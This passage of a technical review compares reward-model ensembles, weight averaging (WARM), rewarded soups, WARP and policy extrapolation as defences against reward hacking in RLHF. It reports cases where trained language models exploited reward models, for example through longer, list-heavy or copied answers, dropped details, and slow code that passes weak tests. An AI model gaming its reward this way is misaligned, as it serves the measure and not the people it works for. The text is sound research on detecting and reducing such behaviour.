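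Weight averaging clearly beat prediction ensembling in reinforcement learning, but the evidence is limited to combinations of two reward models. Ramé and colleagues did not test larger ensembles because of the computation required, so their results don't show whether an ensemble of six would match a weight average of six.

### Errors that every reward model shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested larger prediction ensembles of five members each. In one type, the members shared a pretrained model and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In the other, each member came from a different pretraining run. Each ensemble scored an answer by taking the mean of its members' scores. The next table shows the percentage of cases in which the selected answers beat answers from the initial policy, according to a larger reward model.

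| Task | Single reward model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64 | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant answers, best of 32 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Both ensembles helped, but the one with different pretraining seeds helped more. The difference was clearest in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models. The table below gives the larger reward model's scores for the assistant's answers after training with three penalties.

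| Reward used in training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Different fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Different pretraining seeds | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

A weaker penalty lets the policy follow the reward more closely. With a single reward model, the answers got worse each time the penalty was weakened. The ensemble with different fine-tuning seeds also led to worse answers, but only at weaker penalties, while the one with different pretraining seeds lost only part of its gain. With the largest reward models, answers did not get worse over this range in any of the three setups, and the scores at the weakest penalty were 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55, respectively.

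The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it might share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a judge that had not seen these data, a separate language model, and found more reward hacking. This result is a reason to be cautious about WARM's control reward, which comes from a model that was pretrained separately but learned from similar preference data.

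Some failures affected even the ensembles with different pretraining seeds:

- **Lists.** About 8 percent of the assistant answers in the preference data contained lists. After training on the ensemble's reward, the share was about 50 percent.
- **Length and copying.** Summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. The preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
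- **Missing details.** When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong.

In each case, all members of the ensemble scored the change as an improvement. They had learned a weak pattern from the same data and extended it far beyond the range in which it held. Their shared error belongs to the bias term in the error formula used earlier, so averaging more models doesn't reduce it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for policies. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it approaches the best policy for the members' mean reward, including any bias in that mean.

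WARM has the same limit. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) reports that existing remedies, including WARM, could not stop training from amplifying a bias that occurred mainly in high-quality answers unless they also made the answers worse.

### The cost of shared pretraining

Weight averaging normally can't combine models with different pretraining seeds, because networks from separate pretraining runs lie in different loss basins. The closest counterpart to weight averaging in these experiments is therefore the ensemble of models with different fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-N selection, that ensemble achieved 38 to 70 percent of the gain from the ensemble with different pretraining seeds, across both tasks and all three model sizes.

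WARM may do better than these figures suggest. The reward models it averages also differ in their learning rates, dropout rates and starting checkpoints, and weight averaging does more than prediction ensembling to weaken features that only a few runs learned. But none of this helps if the pretrained model makes every run likely to make the same mistake.

An engineer with several pretrained models could combine both methods by averaging the weights of the reward models fine-tuned from each pretrained model, then averaging the scores of the resulting models. With three pretrained models and six fine-tuning runs for each, three models would score each answer instead of 18. Fine-tuning errors would partly cancel when the weights are averaged, and pretraining errors would partly cancel when the scores are averaged. Errors from the preference data would remain. Few teams can afford to pretrain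 a large model several times, but they could use published models from different developers, since averaging scores doesn't require the same architecture. They would first have to put the scores on a common scale.

### When reward models disagree

A prediction ensemble can also lower the reward when its members disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table shows how each method would score two answers, with the last method subtracting half the variance.

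| Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The mean is higher for the first answer because of one unusually high score, which may be an error. The other two rules rank the second answer higher.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the training data in place of humans. Five much smaller reward models, which differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, learned from these labels. In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved the final result over a single reward model by up to about 30 percent, and by up to about 75 percent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, the mean showed signs of reward hacking, but the two cautious rules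 did not.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing reward hacking took a penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy clearly worse. With noisy labels, the variance between the reward models grew about two and a half times when the policy was trained on their mean, but only by about 20 percent when the reward subtracted part of the variance. A policy trained on the mean therefore moves toward answers on which the reward models disagree.

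WARM can't apply the cautious rules because it keeps only one model, but it may be less sensitive to a single high score than the ensemble mean. In the simplified network from the section on surviving features, a feature that one of five runs learned keeps 1/25 of its strength in a weight average and 1/5 in an ensemble. If such a feature caused the score of 5 in the table, the weight average would score the first answer at about 1.16, compared with 1.80 for the ensemble mean, and would correctly favor the second. Real networks won't follow this calculation exactly.

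It is also unclear how much the cautious rules help outside the simulation. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with real preference data, they made little difference, and the mean was usually among the best. The two studies had different sources of error. Coste and colleagues added random errors to the labels, which affect the reward models differently and make them disagree. Real preference data also contain regular patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which all the models learn, so rules based on disagreement can't detect the errors that result.

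Engineers can also keep some of the disagreement with little extra computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a reward model with three last layers, each of which produces its own score. In a simulation with a larger model as the judge, this avoided much of the reward hacking seen with a single score. But the three layers share all their features, so their scores can differ only because each layer uses those features differently.

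### Rival methods

Recent papers use WARM as a baseline more often than they study it directly. For example, *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) compares its method with a weight average of six reward models and with prediction ensembles of five. Nobody seems to have repeated the original WARM experiments with human judges.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents InfoRM, a method meant to remove irrelevant features within a single reward model. InfoRM compresses each answer into a small representation. Training favors representations that predict people's preferences and penalizes keeping other information about the answer. Answers that exploit the reward tend to lie far from ordinary answers in this representation, so an engineer can detect them or penalize the distance while training the language model.

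With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained with InfoRM consistently did better than those trained with a standard reward model, and adding the distance penalty improved them further. But compressing the representation can't remove a feature such as length if that feature predicts the labels.

Ackermann and colleagues instead correct for the change in the policy's answers. Every so often, they stop reinforcement learning and retrain the reward model on the original pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. The weight of a pair is

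[π(y⁺) · π(y⁻)] / [π₀(y⁺) · π₀(y⁻)],

where π and π₀ are the probabilities of the answers under the current and the initial policy. If the current policy is twice as likely to write one answer and three times as likely to write the other, the pair counts six times. The method needs no new labels, and it outperformed standard RLHF on both summaries and assistant answers. Its weakness is that a few pairs can dominate the training once the policy has moved far away. Averaging the weights of several reward models might reduce the resulting noise, so the two methods could complement each other.

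Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how well a second, small model can reconstruct the prompt from the answer. They use this measure in training so that the reward model favors answers that address the question over those that are merely long or flattering. With a nine-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 83.2 to 86.8 percent. Accuracy on its safety questions fell from 89.7 to 88.2 percent, partly because a good answer to a harmful request may have to depart from what the prompt asks for. They left WARM out of their comparison because it requires several training runs, so their results don't show which method is better.

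Accuracy on a fixed test such as RewardBench is weak evidence of resistance to reward hacking. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a method that removes a bias from one that shifts the policy toward another bias. In one of their experiments, a length penalty shortened a language model's answers as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They reviewed 30 published remedies for reward-model biases and found that none had been published with enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

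Their remedy is to test the answers that a policy produces after optimization and to track properties such as length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. The WARM experiments did test the trained policies' own summaries, with the control reward and PaLM-L as judges, but Ramé and colleagues reported overall quality and not whether the summaries became longer or copied more from the posts. Measuring length and copying in policies trained on one, six and ten reward models would show whether averaging reduces the failures that Eisenstein and colleagues found or only delays them.

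## What happens when the trained policies are averaged?

Engineers can average the policies trained with reinforcement learning, as well as the reward models used to train them. If each policy was trained on a different reward, averaging produces a compromise between the rewards, and users can choose how to weight them after training. If all the policies were trained on the same reward, the merged policy can achieve a higher reward without moving further from the starting model. Neither kind of merging corrects an error present in every reward used for training.

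### One reward for many people

A reward model can be wrong because it predicts people's preferences badly. But even a perfect predictor leaves a second kind of misspecification, because people want different things. One reader wants a summary that covers every point of an article, and another wants one that contains nothing the article doesn't support. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rewarded soups* that no single policy can suit both.

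According to Ramé and colleagues, people who label preference data agree only about 65 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement is noise, which Ramé and colleagues found they could reduce by averaging reward models, a method they call WARM. The rest reflects real differences of opinion, which a single score hides.

The usual solution is to train one policy on a sum of rewards with fixed weights, such as half for completeness and half for faithfulness. The developer chooses the compromise for everyone before training starts. Multi-objective reinforcement learning offers several compromises by training a separate policy for each, so ten compromises take ten training runs.

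### Mixing policies instead of rewards

A rewarded soup mixes the weights of the policies instead of the rewards:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions, and make one copy for each of N rewards.
2. Train each copy with reinforcement learning on its own reward. This gives the policies θ₁, …, θ_N.
3. Average them as λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N, where the coefficients are not negative and add up to 1.
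4. Test several sets of coefficients on held-out examples, and keep the one that best fits the user's preferences.

Step 4 needs no training, so a new user with different preferences costs only a few more tests. The method relies on a form of linear mode connectivity that has to hold for every reward R:

R(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R(θ₁) + … + λ_NR(θ_N).

Ramé and colleagues found that when two policies shared a starting point, their equal mixture generally scored at least the average of their individual scores, even when training lasted twice as long. If the policies scored 2 and 0 for completeness, for example, the mixture would need to score at least 1 to meet this condition.

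A good set of mixtures should lie on the Pareto front. A policy is on this front if no other available policy does better on one reward without doing worse on another. Suppose policy A scores 8 for completeness and 3 for faithfulness, policy B scores 6 on both, and policy C scores 5 on both. A and B are on the front, but C is not, because B beats it on both rewards. Nobody knows the true front for a large network, so Ramé and colleagues compared their mixtures with policies trained directly on weighted sums of the same rewards.

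In the main text experiment, they trained LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, to summarize Reuters news. One reward model scored completeness and the other faithfulness. They repeated the experiment with Reddit posts. For image captions, the rewards were BLEU1, which measures how many of the generated caption's words also appear in captions written by people, and ROUGE, which measures how much of the human captions the generated caption covers. The table gives the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower numbers are better.

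| Task | Rewarded soup | Direct training on mixed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit summaries | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

Direct training did better than rewarded soups on news, slightly worse on Reddit and equally well on captions. But each rewarded soup needed only two training runs, while direct training needed a separate run for every mixture. Ramé and colleagues also averaged five captioning networks, each trained for a different metric. The averaged network beat their starting network on every metric except CIDEr, which the starting network had already been trained to maximize.

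An averaged policy sometimes scores higher on a reward than the policy trained directly on that reward. With an image generator and two reward models for beauty, giving the second policy a 10 or 20 percent share of the average raised the score on the first policy's own reward. Ramé and colleagues suspect that averaging also removed some random variation between runs, as it does in an ordinary model soup.

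The method works less well when the rewards conflict strongly. When Ramé and colleagues added a third reward for images that a safety filter did not flag, direct training did better than the rewarded soup. The filter flagged low-quality images less often, so this reward conflicted with the other two. Policies trained on opposed rewards probably end up with weights that are further apart, which makes them harder to average.

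### How to choose the coefficients

It seems natural to copy the user's preferences, so that a reward with a weight of 75 percent gives its policy a share of 75 percent. A model with a single weight θ shows when this is right. Let the rewards be −θ², which is highest at θ = 0, and −(θ − 2)², which is highest at θ = 2. A user who gives them weights of 0.25 and 0.75 wants to maximize

−0.25θ² − 0.75(θ − 2)².

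The derivative is −0.5θ − 1.5(θ − 2), which is zero at θ = 1.5. This is the weighted average of the two optima, 0.25 · 0 + 0.75 · 2.

If the first reward is instead −4θ², its optimum is still 0, but the reward falls four times as fast around it. The derivative of the combined reward becomes −2θ − 1.5(θ − 2), and the best θ is about 0.86, still between the two optima. The second policy's share is now 43 percent. A share of 75 percent would give a combined reward of −2.44, compared with −1.71 at the best point.

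For two rewards of the form −ηᵢ(θ − θᵢ)² with preferences μ₁ and μ₂, the general solution is

θ = (μ₁η₁θ₁ + μ₂η₂θ₂) / (μ₁η₁ + μ₂η₂).

The preferences give the right coefficients only if both rewards have the same curvature η. Multiplying a reward by four also multiplies its curvature by four, and separately trained reward models have no common scale. It is therefore safer to test several coefficients on held-out examples than to use the preferences as coefficients. In the captioning experiment, both approaches came close to the best result.

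With more than one weight, the best policy may not lie on the line between the trained policies at all. Let the weights be a and b, and let the rewards be

R₁ = −4a² − b² and R₂ = −(a − 2)² − 4(b − 2)².

The first reward depends more strongly on a, and the second on b. The table shows the results for a user who values both rewards equally.

| Policy | Weights (a, b) | Mean of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|
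| Trained on R₁ | (0, 0) | −10 |
| Trained on R₂ | (2, 2) | −10 |
| Best mixture | (1, 1) | −5 |
| Best possible | (0.4, 1.6) | −3.2 |

The best possible policy keeps a close to the first optimum and b close to the second. A rewarded soup can't do this, because it uses the same coefficients for every weight. Ramé and colleagues prove a limit on how much this costs. Let M be the largest ratio between the curvatures of the two rewards along any weight, and let Δ be the amount that each reward loses at the other's optimum, assuming that both lose the same amount. For a user who values both equally, their limit simplifies to

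shortfall ≤ ¼ · ((M − 1)/(M + 1))² · Δ.

In the example, M is 4 and Δ is 20, so the limit is 1.8, exactly the difference between −3.2 and −5. The limit is about 3 percent of Δ for M = 2 and 17 percent for M = 10, so mixing is nearly optimal for similar rewards and less reliable for very different ones, which agrees with the experiments. The proof assumes that the rewards are quadratic and that each weight affects them independently. These assumptions are at best roughly true of policies that stay close together.

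Real networks also show signs of this limit. When Ramé and colleagues added a third captioning network, trained on an equal mix of BLEU1 and ROUGE, to the average, the Pareto front improved. An engineer who has the compute for one more run could use it to train a policy on a mix of the rewards.

### WARP: three kinds of averaging for one reward

In *WARP* (weight averaged rewarded policies), Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) instead use averaging to get a higher reward for a given Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. All their policies train on the same reward. A policy with a small divergence has kept more of what it learned earlier and has had less opportunity to exploit the reward model. WARP averages weights at three stages.

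The first stage changes the anchor, the model from which the KL penalty measures the policy's distance. The anchor is normally a frozen copy of the starting model. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* criticizes this arrangement because it confines the search to a narrow region of parameter space. WARP instead uses an exponential moving average of the policy itself as the anchor, which it updates after every step:

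anchor ← 0.99 · anchor + 0.01 · policy.

The starting model's share of the anchor falls to 37 percent after 100 steps and to less than 0.01 percent after 1,000. After that, the penalty limits how quickly the policy moves but hardly limits how far it can get from the starting model.

Ramé and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 7B language model, with runs of up to 9,000 steps. With a frozen anchor, the reward stopped rising at about −0.62 when the penalty was β = 0.1 and at about −0.46, a better score, when it was β = 0.01. Without a penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but the divergence reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, a sign of reward hacking. The moving anchor with β = 0.1 matched the frozen-anchor run with β = 0.01 at low divergence, then reached higher rewards.

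The second stage merges policies from separate runs, which differ only in the order of the prompts. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes that two runs made to the starting weights, and let Ω be the angle between them. A plain average of the changes is shorter than either one unless they point the same way. WARP uses spherical interpolation, which preserves their length if both are equally long:

θ_start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂.

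In these experiments, the changes were almost at right angles to each other. For Ω = 90° and λ = ½, the formula multiplies each change by 0.71 instead of 0.5, so the merged policy lies in the same direction from the start as the plain average but about 1.4 times as far away. WARP applies the formula separately to each of the network's 28 layers because the angle can differ between layers.

Spherical interpolation achieved a higher reward than either policy and slightly increased the divergence. Plain averaging mainly reduced the divergence and had less effect on the reward. Model Stock would have been useless here, because it restores the starting weights when the policies' weight changes are at right angles.

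Merging more policies, up to five, gave better results. Averaging four checkpoints from one run did not help. Ramé and colleagues take this as a sign that the checkpoints were too similar. On DomainBed, by contrast, averaging within one run provided most of the gain.

The third stage averages the merged policy with its starting point, as WiSE-FT does for image classifiers, with η as the merged policy's share. If the network is roughly linear in its weights, a policy with η = 0.3 has at most 30 percent of the merged policy's divergence. In the experiments, it kept more than 30 percent of the gain in reward. Lowering η from 1 to 0 therefore produced a range of policies that, at the same divergence, achieved higher rewards than any checkpoint of the original runs.

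The policy with η = 0.3 can also serve as the starting point for another round of all three stages. A second round that started from η = 0.5 did better at high divergence, but one that started from η = 0.3 did better below a divergence of about 65. The smaller step leaves more room for later rounds, as a smaller learning rate does in ordinary training.

### How much did WARP improve the answers?

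Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds with two policies each and compared the answers with those of three models from the company Mistral. A much better answer scored 1.5, a better one 1 and a slightly better one 0.5, and worse answers got negative scores. The table gives the mean score against each model. Google had already released the two versions of Gemma.

| Compared with | Gemma 1.0 | Gemma 1.1 | One run with a moving anchor | WARP, first round | WARP, third round | WARP, fifth round |
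|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, first version | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B, second version | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The single run with a moving anchor was about as good as Gemma 1.1. The first round of WARP added 0.05 to 0.07 points, and three rounds added 0.08 to 0.11. These gains are modest on a scale where "slightly better" is worth 0.5, and they stopped after the third round. Some of the improvement could come from longer training, since the first three rounds took 46,000 steps in total, compared with 9,000 for the single run.

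The policy from the third round beat Gemma 1.1 on all six standard benchmarks. It scored 66.8 on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), compared with 55.6 for Gemma 1.1, and 57.6 on general knowledge (MMLU), compared with 56.4. This suggests that WARP did not damage the model's other abilities. These results do not show how much averaging contributed, because Ramé and colleagues did not report the same benchmarks for a single run.

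The reward curves are weaker evidence of quality than these comparisons, because a policy that exploits the reward model would also produce a good curve. The WARM experiments used a stronger reward model to check the results, but Ramé and colleagues had none because they trained with their largest. They found one clear example of exploitation, in which answers grew longer as the divergence increased. At the same divergence, the third round's answers were also longer than the first round's, so repeated averaging had raised the reward partly by making the answers wordier.

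### Going beyond the trained policies

The formula for mixing two policies also works with coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1, which is called extrapolation. If a weight is 1.0 in one policy and 1.2 in the other, the midpoint is 1.1, and continuing past the second policy by the distance between the two gives 1.4. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) uses extrapolation to suppress a form of reward hacking.

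They trained language models with up to 32 billion parameters to solve programming problems. The reward was 1 if a program passed a set of tests and 0 otherwise. A loose reward used only tests with small inputs, so a slow program could pass. A strict reward used all the tests, including large inputs on which slow programs run out of time or memory. The policies trained on the two rewards shared a starting point. In a mixture of a loose and a strict policy, α is the strict policy's share.

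On hard problems, the strict policy exceeded the time or memory limit less often than the loose one, but it wrote more programs that crashed or gave wrong answers. The share of solved problems hardly changed. Mixtures of the two policies showed the same trade-off as policies trained on rewards of intermediate strictness.

The trade-off continued outside the trained range. For α between −0.5 and 1.5, the share of solved problems stayed almost constant, while a higher α led to fewer slow programs and more incorrect ones. At more extreme values, the models increasingly failed to produce a readable program, often because they reached their token limit. The usable range of α was narrower for a model with 7 billion parameters.

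Extrapolation also made correct programs faster. Zheng and colleagues compared the strict policy with the extrapolated policy at α = 2 on 141 problems that both solved. The extrapolated policy's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average (95 percent interval 1.04 to 1.27). On problems where the strict policy's program took more than a second, the extrapolated policy's programs ran 1.30 times as fast.

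A program that exceeds a limit can also be incorrect, and counting it only as a limit failure would make the trade-off look stronger than it is. Zheng and colleagues checked for this and reclassified between 5 and 32 percent of these failures as incorrect programs, but the trade-off remained.

So extrapolation suppresses the unwanted behavior without improving the model's overall programming ability, but it changes which problems the model solves. About 47 percent of the hard problems were solvable at some values of α but not at others, so sampling from several mixtures can find more solutions. With 250 attempts per problem, a group of five policies beat the best single one by 3.3 percent. This figure is probably too high because the researchers chose the group using the same problems. On newer problems, the group helped only when the number of attempts was large enough.

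Other methods extrapolate along a single training path. According to Zheng and colleagues, ExPO continues the change from a supervised model to one trained on preferences, and AlphaRL continues the change from early to late reinforcement learning. Such a path combines everything that training changed, so it is harder to interpret than the direction between two policies that differ only in how strict their reward is. Even that direction affected correctness as well as speed.

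Extrapolation works better in some directions than in others. In another test, Zheng and colleagues combined a policy that did best with one attempt per problem and a policy that did best with many. Interpolating between them gave a smooth range of compromises, but extrapolating beyond them added little.

### An error in every reward

All these methods choose among policies that known rewards have produced. They can fix a wrong balance between the rewards, but not a mistake that the rewards share. Suppose each reward Rᵢ is the sum of a quality Tᵢ that people want and the same unwanted bonus b for long answers. Since the coefficients add up to 1,

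λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ = λ₁T₁ + λ₂T₂ + b.

The bonus b is the same for every choice of coefficients, so trying more of them can't remove it. Adding a third reward with the same bonus can't remove it either. Extrapolation doesn't help, because the difference R₂ − R₁ = T₂ − T₁ does not contain b. Policies are not exactly linear in their rewards, but two policies that learned to write equally long answers give no direction toward shorter ones.

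If only the first reward contains the bonus, the sum contains λ₁b, and a smaller λ₁ reduces it. A user who sees that the answers are too long can then choose a better mixture. Ramé and colleagues prove that if the user's preference is a weighted sum of the available rewards, and the mixtures cover the whole Pareto front, then one of the mixtures is the best possible policy for that user. The proof doesn't cover preferences that no weighted sum of the rewards can express. Mixtures can still help in such cases, since in the captioning experiments they often beat both original policies on metrics that neither had been trained on.

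The policies in WARP shared a length problem. To reduce it, Ramé and colleagues trained one policy with a penalty of 0.0005 per unit of length and merged it with a policy trained without the penalty. The merged policy wrote shorter answers and achieved a better trade-off between reward and divergence. But averaging could reduce the shared error only after somebody had noticed it and changed one of the rewards.
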